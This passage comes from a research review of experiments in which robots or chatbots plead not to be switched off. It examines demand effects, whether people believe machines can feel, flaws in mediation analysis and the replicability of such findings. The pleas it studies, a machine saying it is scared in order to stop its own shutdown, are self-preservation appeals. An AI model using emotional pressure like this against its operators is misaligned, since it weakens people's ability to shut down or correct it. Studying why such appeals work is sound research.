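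These limits also have sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the lower limit would be about 6 points, twice the limit. To measure the limit to within 3 points, the researcher would need almost 1,500 people per group, which is possible online but hardly possible in a laboratory with one robot. de Quidt and colleagues found that they could use fewer participants by repeating a task at the end of a study with a hint added, and this gave similar ranges. The method would work less well for a plea, because the second plea would no longer surprise participants.

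The method also depends on the explicit hint being stronger than the one in the situation. de Quidt and colleagues show why with a model of how people combine the two. Suppose the plea suggests that the researchers want people to spare the machine, while the statement suggests the opposite. Let *p* be how informative a participant considers the plea and *q* how informative she considers the statement, each from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (certainly true). Her resulting belief is:

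b = (p − q) / (1 − pq)

The value of *b* ranges from −1, where she is sure the researchers want the machine off, to 1, where she is sure they want it left on. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8, *b* is about −0.38, so the statement has reversed her belief and the limit is valid. If *q* is only 0.4, *b* is about +0.26. She still thinks sparing the machine would please the researchers, so the 24% in the example would be too high, and the true effect of fear could be less than 3 points. One sentence in the instructions may well be a weaker cue than a robot begging a few minutes later. The strong wording would be safer, but it would give a wider range.

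The statement must also leave the rest of the situation unchanged. Telling a participant "We expect people to switch the machine off" could reassure her that doing so is harmless. She might then switch it off because she was less worried about damage, and the researcher would mistake this for a wish to please.

People who defy the experimenter could also spoil the method, but they seem to be rare. When de Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task without a hint and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite.

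### How large are demand effects?

In the 11 tasks, the behaviour of people given opposite weak hints differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and de Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. With strong hints the difference was 0.6 standard deviations, so people can respond a good deal when they know what the researcher wants.

Mummolo and Peterson found even weaker demand effects. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, including one in which people chose between news stories from friendly or unfriendly outlets. Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it. They also offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, this payment increased the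 effect by 14 points in one experiment and by 5 in another, though the second increase was only borderline significant. In samples from a survey company, even the payment made no detectable difference.

Inattention may be part of the reason, since many participants could not identify the hypothesis just after reading it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post about the surveys, objects that this inattention, rather than any resistance to pleasing researchers, may explain the missing demand effects. Someone is unlikely to miss what a study is about when the robot in front of her has just begged her not to switch it off.

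Mummolo and Peterson limit their conclusion to surveys that people complete on their own. They describe automated studies as a "least-likely case" for demand effects, and say that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues people pick up from researchers in person. The online experiments by Woodley and colleagues, which also found no demand effects, lack those cues too.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) acted like dishonest researchers trying to manufacture a result. They gave strong hints in opposite directions to the two sides of four classic comparisons, drawing participants from one laboratory pool and two online pools. All three pools responded very little, and the hints did not eliminate or reverse any of the effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a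 review of such work, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

This makes it harder to dismiss a switch-off result just by mentioning demand effects. But the evidence comes mainly from economic games and surveys, where the researchers chose how strong to make the hint. In a switch-off experiment, the treatment itself contains a dramatic hint.

In the 2018 experiment, 14 of 85 people left the robot on, so the standard deviation of that choice was about 37 percentage points. By a rough conversion, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 5 points, and one of 0.6 would be about 22. The difference between plea and silence was 28 points, so demand could account for a good part of the plea's effect but probably not all of it. The estimate is uncertain because the tasks varied widely. In the most responsive task, behavior shifted by 1.06 standard deviations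 under strong hints, which would be about 39 points.

The effect of fear alone is more vulnerable to demand effects because it is likely to be smaller. If adding "I am scared" to a request keeps another 8% of people from switching the machine off, even a modest demand effect could produce most of that difference. But a bare request from the machine is also unexpected, so people in both groups would have reason to suspect that the researchers were interested in their reaction. Much of the demand effect might then cancel out, which is another advantage of comparing a fearful plea with a bare request instead of with silence.

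To test whether the reassuring results carry over to a face-to-face plea, researchers could give the two opposite hints both to people with an experimenter in the room and to people instructed by a computer. If the hints moved people much further apart when the experimenter was present, the online studies would be a poor guide to how much of a robot's apparent persuasiveness comes from participants' wish to help.

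## Apparent sentience: what people think the machine can feel

Someone who pities a pleading machine seems to assume that it can feel. Besides this apparent sentience, a pleading machine makes other impressions, and a broad questionnaire score, such as how "human" a robot seems, can rise because of any of them. Each can occur without the others:

| Impression | What the observer thinks | Example |
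|---|---|---|
| Apparent sentience | It can feel | A dish of lab-grown brain tissue that a visitor thinks may feel pain, though she doesn't care |
| Autonomy | It governs itself | A trading program that sets its own targets |
| Animacy | It seems alive | A plastic bag scuttling across a road |
| Human-likeness | It resembles a person | A shop mannequin |
| Likeability | It is pleasant | A favourite mug |
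| Moral concern | It would be wrong to harm it | A sacred stone |

Psychologists often divide perceptions of mind into experience (the capacity to feel hunger, fear or pain, for example) and agency (the capacity for self-control or memory, for example). In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) associate sentience mainly with experience, but say it can also affect how much agency people perceive. Pauketat and colleagues cite the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example of autonomy without sentience, and say that a sentient machine without autonomy is harder to imagine. This may be why people who read that a machine has feelings also think it has a will.

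In the robot-arm experiment in *It was Tragic*, only the arm's shutdown movement differed between the two groups. Most students who saw the arm collapse spoke of death, yet they rated it as less alive than the other group did (2.68 against 3.09). They also rated it as less intelligent (3.05 against 3.61) and less likeable (3.49 against 3.84). The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for the differences in aliveness and intelligence, but its test statistics correspond to about 0.02 in an ordinary two-sided test. The difference in likeability is borderline.

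People can call a shutdown a death without thinking the machine was especially lively. The questionnaire did not ask whether the arm could feel, and "dying" may have been a figure of speech, as when people say a phone battery is dying.

### Belief or habit

An operator could respond to a machine's plea by leaving it on because she thinks it is afraid and she cares about that. She could also believe that the machine feels nothing but respond out of habit, as she would to a frightened person.

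The habit account comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers and other media much as they treat people. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in these experiments returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it if it was on their team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. In one well-known experiment, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different computer or on paper. Anthis and colleagues explain that such responses need no conscious belief, because people may just be applying etiquette and other social scripts.

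Given these findings, people probably don't need to believe a machine can feel in order to show it small courtesies. But a kind rating has no downside, whereas leaving a faulty machine on may have a serious one. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) points out that people apply only some of their social habits to computers.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human who performed equally well. People trusted and adapted to both about equally. But they were less generous towards machines, with a medium-to-large difference, and showed less moral engagement, which includes guilt.

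This pattern is hard to reconcile with a media equation that covers every response. It fits better with what Zhou and colleagues call the threshold model, in which automatic reactions are the same towards human and machine partners, but deliberate ones are stronger towards a partner that people believe is human. On that view, an operator might pause for a few seconds out of habit and still refuse two minutes later because of what she believes about her partner. The evidence is indirect, because people think humans differ from machines in many ways besides having feelings.

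### Telling people that the machine feels nothing

Researchers could test the two accounts by telling participants beforehand that the machine has no feelings. If people respond because they believe the machine can feel, a plea such as "I am scared" should then work no better than the same request with a neutral reason. If they respond out of habit, the information should change little, because they never thought the machine could feel.

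Neither result would be conclusive. If the warning about the machine's lack of feelings had an effect, that may be because it made people stop and think, which could break a habit without changing any belief. A comparison group should therefore get a briefing that makes them think about the machine just as much. If the warning had no effect, people might still be responding to an impression of feeling that they consciously reject. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, compares such impressions to persistent cognitive illusions, because a person may reject the idea that a chatbot is conscious and still be unable to stop feeling that they are talking to someone.

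*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 22 people chatted with a chatbot called Day. Half of them said that it had its own agenda. After the researchers showed them the strategies programmed into Day, all 22 revised their view of it, yet they went on saying things like "Day wanted depth". Participants also reported guilt after taunting Day, although they knew it was artificial. But revealing Day's strategies is different from telling people that it had no feelings. The participants' wording is also weak evidence that they thought it had any, since people say that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer.

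Banks and Li (2026) tested this more directly in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and randomly assigned them to read one of two descriptions of Jackie, a character in the companion app Replika. One said Jackie simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", while the other credited Jackie with "deep mind and emotion". Everyone then chatted with the same Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

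Banks and Li reasoned that describing Jackie as having a mind should make no difference if people merely follow social scripts. The description did somewhat raise ratings of how far people could feel in step with Jackie, but not of how far Jackie could inspire or improve them. This modestly supports the belief account. But the same description also gave Jackie "a warm personality" that offers meaningful social connections, so people may have been responding to the promise of warmth. The descriptions may also have convinced few people. Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's capacity for experience at only 2.29 out of 7 on average, though about half had read that its emotions were deep.

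### How many people think AI can feel

About 17% of American adults thought some current AI systems were sentient in the newest survey, Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which questioned 1,344 people in November 2026. The figure was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT, and about one in five in 2023. The share who saw AI as having emotions rose between 2021 and 2023 but has since fallen back, although far more people now use AI.

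Surveys that ask different questions about AI sentience get very different answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues report asking 825 American adults in 2024 how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% and the average 16%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. In a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, reported by the University of Waterloo, two thirds of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

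These results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels something could reasonably decline to call it sentient when asked outright, but still choose a point just above zero on a scale of consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that calling a chatbot conscious can express various mental states, so a researcher should not assume that each such statement reports a settled belief.

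In the University of Waterloo survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to see it as conscious. An operator who works with an AI system every day might come to see it the same way, but the survey can't show that use caused the impression. People who already think a chatbot has a mind may enjoy using it more.

If a machine's expressed fear sways only operators who believe it can feel, the surveys put a rough limit on how much such appeals can do. If 17% of operators thought their system could feel, adding fear to a request could stop at most 17% of shutdowns. The real share of believers might be smaller, because a person can think that some AI is sentient without thinking so of a program that orders warehouse stock. But the limit would not hold if the plea itself convinced people that the machine could feel.

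### Describing a machine as sentient

Beliefs about a machine's mind must also matter to people before they can affect a shutdown. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments on this about Corion, the fictional AI assistant. The first two each varied one trait. In one, 254 people read either that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, or that it could do neither. In the other, 256 people read that it either had or lacked feelings. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

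The table shows how far each description raised average ratings, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Autonomy description | Sentience description |
|---|---|---|
| Corion governs itself | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion can feel | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
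| Advanced AI should be banned | 0.12 (p = 0.335) | 0.30 |

The sentience description changed people's view of Corion a lot but their moral concern only slightly. One reason may be that the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and someone could feel sorry for Corion without changing her mind about all of them. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would have left Corion running.

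Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied whether participants read that Corion could govern itself and whether they read that it could feel. People who read that it had neither capacity expressed less moral concern for AIs than the other three groups did, including the group that read that Corion governed itself but felt nothing. In the larger experiment, describing Corion as having both capacities raised concern only a little more than describing it as having one. So an operator who spares a machine after learning that it has no feelings may be acting out of respect for what she sees as its will, rather than pity or habit.

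An online experiment with 1,163 Americans compared a wider range of features. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose between descriptions that vary in many respects at once. Each participant saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and said which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. The researchers varied 11 features at random, showing seven of them to each person, and estimated how much each feature raised an AI's chance of being chosen:

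| Feature (strongest level compared with none) | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

The other two features were intelligence, which also had a positive effect, and the AI's purpose, where social companionship attracted the most concern.

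An AI that pleads to stay on is expressing emotion and trying to avoid damage, and both features made harming an AI seem worse to participants. But the descriptions never said that an AI had feelings. Participants may have inferred feelings from the expressed emotion, or just thought an expressive AI was friendlier. Acting on moral judgments mattered about as much as expressing emotion, so people seem to care about more than whether a machine can suffer. Participants also had to pick one AI from each pair, even if they thought harming either was fine, so the percentages show only which of the two they would protect first.

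### Why mediation analysis does not establish the cause

A researcher who finds that a plea works may want to know whether it worked by making the machine seem sentient. The usual method is to ask participants afterwards how much they thought the machine could feel, then run a mediation analysis. Let Z be 1 for people who heard the plea and 0 for the rest, let M be the rating of the machine's feelings, and let Y be 1 for people who left it on. In its simplest form, the analysis fits two equations:

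M = a₀ + aZ + error

Y = c₀ + c′Z + bM + error

The product *a* × *b* is the part of the plea's effect that supposedly passes through perceived sentience, and *c′* is the rest. Random assignment of the plea supports a causal reading of *a* but not of *b*, because nobody assigned the sentience ratings at random. The analysis therefore has to assume that nothing else makes the same people both give higher ratings and spare the machine.

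That assumption can easily fail. Suppose that half of the participants are tender-hearted and half are tough-minded, and that the tender-hearted are more generous both in their ratings and in what they do for others. Suppose also that the plea works only because people like to grant requests, so that perceived sentience has no influence at all. The results might look like this:

| Participants | Rating without plea | Rating with plea | Left on without plea | Left on with plea |
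|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough-minded | 1 | 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Tender-hearted | 3 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 10% | 30% |

The plea made people 20 percentage points more likely to spare the machine. Among people who heard the same thing, those who rated the machine two points higher were 20 percentage points more likely to spare it, so *b* is 10 percentage points per rating point. The plea raised ratings by one point, so *a* is 1. The analysis multiplies *a* by *b* and attributes 10 of the plea's 20 percentage points to perceived sentience. The true figure is zero, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

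How a machine is treated can also change how much mind people think it has. Someone who has just delayed an experiment for a robot's sake has a motive to decide that it could suffer, while someone who has switched it off has a motive to decide that it could not. Pauketat and colleagues cite studies in which people saw more mind in a digital avatar after someone had harmed it, and in a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. The robot arm's shutdown movement was also enough by itself to change ratings of the machine. In a switch-off experiment, only participants who switch the machine off see it shut down, so their later ratings could differ from other participants' for that reason alone.

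Asking about feelings after the plea but before the decision would avoid both problems. But the question could itself influence the decision, and tender-hearted people would still give higher ratings and spare the machine more often.

Pauketat and colleagues ran an analysis of this kind, which they call exploratory, in their largest experiment. It suggested that perceptions of autonomy and sentience help to explain moral concern. Their main results are better supported because they assigned the descriptions at random. An unmeasured trait can create a false indirect effect in this kind of analysis. It can just as easily hide a real one, so the same weakness affects the 2018 analysis of likeability and hesitation, which found no clear indirect effect.

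### Randomising the belief

A stronger test changes the belief directly and keeps the plea the same. Before participants meet the machine, the researcher randomly assigns them to a briefing that says it can feel or one that says it cannot. Within each group, some people then hear a request with a neutral reason and others hear the same request with an expression of fear. With invented percentages for people who leave the machine on, the belief account might produce this pattern:

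| Briefing | Neutral reason | Expressed fear | Effect of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can feel" | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| "It cannot feel" | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The fearful plea has an effect 11 points larger when people have read that the machine can feel. If habit were responsible, the plea would have about the same effect under both briefings, perhaps 9 points. A researcher who gave everyone the fearful plea and varied only the briefing would see a difference of 21 points (44 − 23). But the briefing makes a 10-point difference even when the machine expresses no fear, so that part may reflect a general reluctance to switch off a sentient machine, or something else in the briefing.

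The test works only if people believe the briefing, and the experience with Jackie suggests that many would not. Telling them that an existing machine can feel would probably also deceive them. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 1%. A more honest version could give one group real arguments that the question is open and the other group real arguments against machine feelings. That would shift beliefs less, so the researcher would need more participants to detect any effect.

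The harder problem is that telling people a machine can feel can lead them to other conclusions about it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, so a sentient machine may seem more capable. It may also seem more dangerous, since 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. A participant might also think that a sentient machine must be rare and expensive, and leave it on for that reason.

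An operator who infers that a machine is capable may take its warning more seriously, while one who infers that it is dangerous may switch it off faster. In the Sentience Institute's 2026 survey, 69% of people supported a ban on creating sentient AI, and some of them might be glad to shut one down. Comșa also cites research linking belief that an AI is conscious to less willingness to follow its advice. A briefing could therefore make people both pity and fear the machine without changing the number of shutdowns.

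Comparing the effect of fear under the two briefings removes any influence that is equally strong for both messages, such as a general wish to protect expensive equipment. It doesn't remove the influence of the extra belief if that belief changes how people interpret the fearful message. For example, "I am scared that I will not start up again" is a more credible warning from a machine that seems able to monitor its own condition.

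A researcher can reduce the problem by telling everyone what the machine can do, what it costs, whether it can cause harm and how often such machines fail to restart. The Corion experiments suggest that this helps. When people read only about Corion's feelings, the description raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. When they also read whether it was autonomous, the effect fell to roughly 0.4 (converted from the published statistics). The briefing should also avoid implying extra abilities. The text about Corion's feelings said it had "unlimited sensing capacities", which might impress someone who didn't care about its feelings.

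Researchers could also give everyone the same machine and vary only what its plea expresses. Both briefings could say that the machine can feel. One would add that its shutdown messages express its feelings, and the other that the manufacturer wrote a standard message that every unit displays, whatever it feels. Capability, danger and price would then be much the same in both groups. A standard message is weaker evidence that this particular machine may not restart, so researchers would still need to tell both groups the failure rate. The method also requires participants to accept that the machine can feel, which most people would probably doubt.

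## How well findings about robots replicate

Studying why a machine's plea persuades people to leave it on is worthwhile only if the plea would work again on new participants. Researchers check this by repeating the experiment with the same method (a direct replication) or by testing the same claim with a different method (a conceptual replication), for example by having a chatbot plead instead of a robot.

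The two kinds overlap, because nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the report of a large replication project, gives the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A researcher repeating it today could show people Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of their own country, depending on what she thinks the original claim was about. Someone repeating the 2018 switch-off experiment by Horstmann and colleagues would face a similar choice. She could use the same model of robot, the Nao, or one that seems as advanced to people now as the Nao did then.

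### Why small experiments exaggerate effects

Small experiments have low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When they do detect one, they tend to overestimate it. Take the earlier invented example, in which expressing fear raises the share of people who leave a machine on from 22% to 30%. Suppose a researcher tests this with 43 people in each group, about as many as heard the plea in 2018. The standard error of the difference is:

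√(0.22 × 0.78 / 43 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 43) ≈ 0.094

A difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 18 points here. The true effect is only 8 points, so an accurate estimate would not be significant. About 13% of such experiments would find a significant effect in the right direction by chance, and their average estimate would be about 23 points, nearly three times the true effect. If journals print mainly significant results, readers will mostly see these inflated estimates, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

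HRI studies are often smaller than that. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, collected typical sample sizes from recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies:

| Topic of the meta-analysis | Studies | Median number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 |
| Design of robots at work | 81 | 22 |
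| The "uncanny valley" (unease at robots that look almost human) | 49 | 21 |

Most effects in this literature also seem to be small or moderate, which makes exaggeration more likely. Running many tests increases the risk of false positives. A researcher who runs five independent tests where no effect exists has a 23% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵). *Crisis Ahead?* cites a meta-analysis that found many uncorrected tests in studies of personal space.

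With 85 participants, the 2018 experiment was larger than most. Its main result was a 28-point gap between plea and silence, and a gap of about 15 points would have been enough for statistical significance. If the true gap is 28 points, another experiment of the same size would have a better than 90% chance of finding a significant one. The 2007 result that people took longer to switch off an intelligent robot is much less secure. Its p-value was 0.048, just under the 0.05 threshold, so even if the true effect is as large as the measured one, a repeat of the same size would have about an even chance of finding no significant effect.

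### What happened when researchers tried again

About half of published findings in the social sciences seem to replicate. A project reported in 2026 retested 274 claims from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough that they were very unlikely to miss an effect of the original size. For 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction. The median correlation, a measure of how strongly two things go together, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. Some decline was expected because the researchers retested only positive results, some of which were partly due to chance. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success.

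Too few studies of human-robot interaction have been replicated to calculate a replication rate. Replication is difficult because robots are expensive and differ between laboratories, and their software is hard to reuse. Riek, Gunes and colleagues cite a check of the 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers could get running, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work. Riek and colleagues add that reviewers favour new ideas and positive results, which gives researchers little reason to repeat old experiments.

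Ullman, Aladia and Malle made the most thorough attempt at replication, after coming to doubt their own study of trust in robots, which had only 42 participants. According to *Crisis Ahead?*, they repeated it with the same robot and 200 people, with a different robot and 140 people, and online with 396 people. None of the three studies reproduced most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding must have been a false positive. Because the study with the original robot also failed, it is hard to attribute the failures to a change of robot.

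A failed replication can also be too small to mean much. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to test whether being watched by a robot changes how well people perform, as being watched by a person is supposed to, an effect called social facilitation. They first tried to produce the effect with a human observer. In one experiment, 45 people matched coloured shapes and answered questions about a story, either alone or with someone else in the room. In another, 31 people did sums for 20 pence per correct answer while a fake software fault made the answers available. The researchers estimated that people cheated in 24% of rounds with an observer and 22% without one. Neither experiment showed a significant effect on performance or cheating, so the researchers did not go on to test robots.

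Irfan and colleagues point out that social facilitation is a small effect, averaging less than 0.2 standard deviations in one review. Even if the effect were 0.2, their first experiment would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting it, so its failure to do so is little evidence against the effect.

Another of their findings bears more directly on switch-off experiments. In the second experiment, people who were alone felt more observed than people who had an observer sitting opposite them (2.69 versus 1.75 on a five-point scale). Irfan and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study makes people feel watched, whoever is in the room. If they are right, the participants in 2018 may have felt watched too, although the experimenter had told them nobody could see or hear them.

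Some findings have been replicated. Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020), in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, tested whether people who share a task with a robot show the same effect as people with a human partner, which is that they respond faster when a signal appears on their own side than on the partner's. They found the effect at all three of their sites, in Germany, the American Midwest and the Mexico–US border region, with 47 to 72 people at each. They built software to make the robot behave identically at every site.

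The behaviour was the same at three sites, but its cause remained uncertain. Riek and colleagues report that the effect was no stronger when people saw the robot as more of an agent. The researchers had also hoped to test a hypothesis about people's perceptions of the robot, but two of the sites lost the necessary data.

### Are people still polite to computers?

The idea that pleas work through habit draws on the finding that people rate a computer more kindly when it asks for the rating itself. Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported this in 1999, with differences of 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations, but each group had only ten people. With groups that small, a difference must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, so a modest politeness effect could have reached significance only if the study greatly overestimated it.

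Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the idea with robots in 2020. They had 107 students chat with a Pepper robot for about a minute and a half and then rate it aloud. Pepper asked the rating questions for some students, and a Nao robot or a tablet asked them for the others. On a five-point scale, Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when it asked the questions, 2.78 when the Nao did and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was significant, and FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study as a failed replication.

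"Failed" is a coarse label for this result. The students rated Pepper 0.41 standard deviations higher when answering Pepper than when answering the Nao, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.88. That rules out an effect as large as the ones Nass reported, but does not rule out a moderate one. The comparison with the tablet gives less support for any politeness effect, because the estimate was close to zero (−0.06, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.41).

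Other attempts have also found little effect. Carolus and colleagues asked 108 people to rate a smartphone. The ratings were about the same whether people gave them on that phone or on another unfamiliar one, and were more critical only when people used their own phone. Tourangeau and colleagues added human touches such as pictures and voices to web and telephone questionnaires, which should have made people care more about giving a good impression. They found only one significant effect, a very small one, across three studies with more than 1,000 people in each.

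The original effect may have been a chance result, or people may have changed since. Gambino, Fox and Ratan argue in *Building a Stronger CASA* that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory should be revised because people, technologies and the ways people use them have all changed since researchers proposed it. Heyselaar's 2023 paper has a blunter title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. "No longer" implies that the theory once did apply, but a new experiment cannot confirm this, because researchers can no longer test people for whom talking to a computer is as new as it was in the 1990s.

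These results weaken the habit explanation of the switch-off experiments. But a plea is a much stronger social cue than a questionnaire, so someone who feels no need to flatter a tablet might still find it hard to ignore a robot that says it is scared.

### Screens, chatbots and a plan for many robots

Researchers could repeat switch-off experiments online with hundreds of participants if people respond to a robot on a screen as they do to one in the room. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, compared physical robots with versions on screens or in virtual reality. The researchers found no significant difference in how human the robots seemed, how strongly people felt their presence or how engaged people were, and they conclude that virtual robots are a viable alternative.

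That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. For the feeling of presence, the average correlation was −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.16. That interval includes a large effect, since a correlation of −0.41 would correspond to a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so a screen may matter in some situations and not in others. None of the three outcomes was a decision about whether to obey or switch off a robot.

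Riek and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues hid a "ghost driver" inside a car that was supposed to be driving itself. People who took part online were less likely to believe the car was autonomous than people who met it on the street. People might similarly doubt a pleading robot they see in a video. If fewer of them then spared it, the researchers could not tell whether the original effect had been exaggerated or viewers had not believed the video.

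Chatbots change faster than robots, which makes replication harder. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-replication of a 2019 study by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen. Chatbot messages in a conversational, human style again gave people a stronger sense of social presence and, through it, a better opinion of the brand. But the effects were generally smaller, and people's familiarity with the brand made no significant difference. The smaller effects could be due to the winner's curse or to seven years of progress in chatbots, since a friendly message may have impressed people more in 2019 than it does now.

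A group of HRI researchers is planning a project called Many Robots, in which many laboratories would run the same experiment at once, as has been done in several other fields. IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), the page for a workshop at a robotics conference, describes the size of the field's replication problem as "yet unknown" and promises a playbook for such projects. According to IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the organisers were still choosing which studies to repeat. They also had to work out which robots to use, how to recruit enough laboratories and how to get the original researchers to cooperate. The project does not seem to have published any results yet.

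The organisers want to choose studies for their theoretical or practical value, not because they are famous or easy to run. The 2018 experiment would be a good candidate because people cite it as evidence about how humans will treat machines that resist shutdown, and its main comparison depends on 14 people who left a robot on.

### Sample size against context

Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, doubts that replication deserves this much effort. The paper responds to a guide to HRI experiments by Hoffman and Zhao, whose example study calls for 64 participants per condition. Fischer argues that such standards would almost rule out studies outside the laboratory, because many workplaces have fewer employees than that and a school class has 20 to 30 children. People who volunteer for laboratory studies tend to be interested in new technology. They also know they are safe, and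 they have nothing to do but deal with the robot.

Fischer expects that many findings from controlled studies will not hold for other people, tasks or descriptions of the robot, because researchers do not yet understand these influences well enough to predict them. The paper's title refers to a medical comparison. A protein that stops a virus in a dish is a useful discovery, but a cure must also reach the right place in the body without killing the patient. Similarly, a signal that works in isolation may work differently in a real conversation, alongside other signals and after weeks of exposure.

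*Crisis Ahead?* accepts much of this. It recommends field studies, long-term studies and qualitative work alongside experiments, and notes that the proposed reforms mostly concern research that tests hypotheses. It also suggests that laboratories share the work when one cannot recruit enough people. Similarly, a dozen companies with ten operators each could run one joint study, though the researchers would have to allow for differences between them.

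Fischer is right that a precise result from students may be a poor guide to how people behave in a control room, but believing that context matters is a reason to use larger samples. To show that a plea works better in one setting than in another, a researcher has to compare two effects, each estimated with some error. If she splits her participants evenly between the settings, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of their average. The 2018 experiment, for example, was too small to show whether the robot's earlier conversational style changed how many people its plea persuaded.

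### Repeating a confounded experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of the switch-off experiments. The Debrecen experiment by Őrsi and colleagues comes closest to a conceptual replication of the 2018 one. About a third of people left the robot on in Debrecen, compared with 30% of those who heard the plea in 2018. This similarity makes it more likely that a substantial minority will at least hold back when a Nao asks them to. But everyone in Debrecen heard the plea, so the result doesn't confirm the 28-point gap that the 2018 experiment found between people who heard it and people who didn't.

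The 2007 experiment, in which nobody spared the begging robot, could be seen as a failed conceptual replication, except that it came before the studies it would have failed to replicate. It differed from those studies in many ways, including its warning about erased memory, but *Crisis Ahead?* warns against using such differences to explain a failure. Unless a theory specifies in advance when an effect should appear, researchers can always find some difference to blame, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

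Even perfect replication would not show how much of the plea's effect comes from its emotional appeal and how much from simply being asked. Suppose ten laboratories repeated the 2018 experiment exactly, with 85 people each, and the average gap was again 28 points. The standard error would fall from 7.4 points to about 2.3, and the confidence interval would narrow from 13–42 points to about 23–32. That would leave no reasonable doubt that the plea works. But none of the laboratories would have tested a request without the emotional appeal, so being asked could still account for 3 of the 28 points or for 23.

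A conceptual replication can do better, but only if it varies the element whose effect is in question. The robot in Debrecen did not hint that it might never restart, yet a similar share of people left it on. This is only slight evidence that the hint was not essential in 2018, because the two studies counted people differently. Both robots combined a request with an expression of fear, so the comparison can't separate their effects. If a chatbot, a robot arm and a warehouse agent each said "Please leave me on, I'm scared" and each persuaded a third of their operators, the effect would look very general, but people might be responding only to the request every time.

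Successful replications could mislead readers if every paper tested the same mixture of emotional appeal and plain instruction but described it as an "emotional appeal". Readers might then take ten agreeing results as strong support for the role of emotion.

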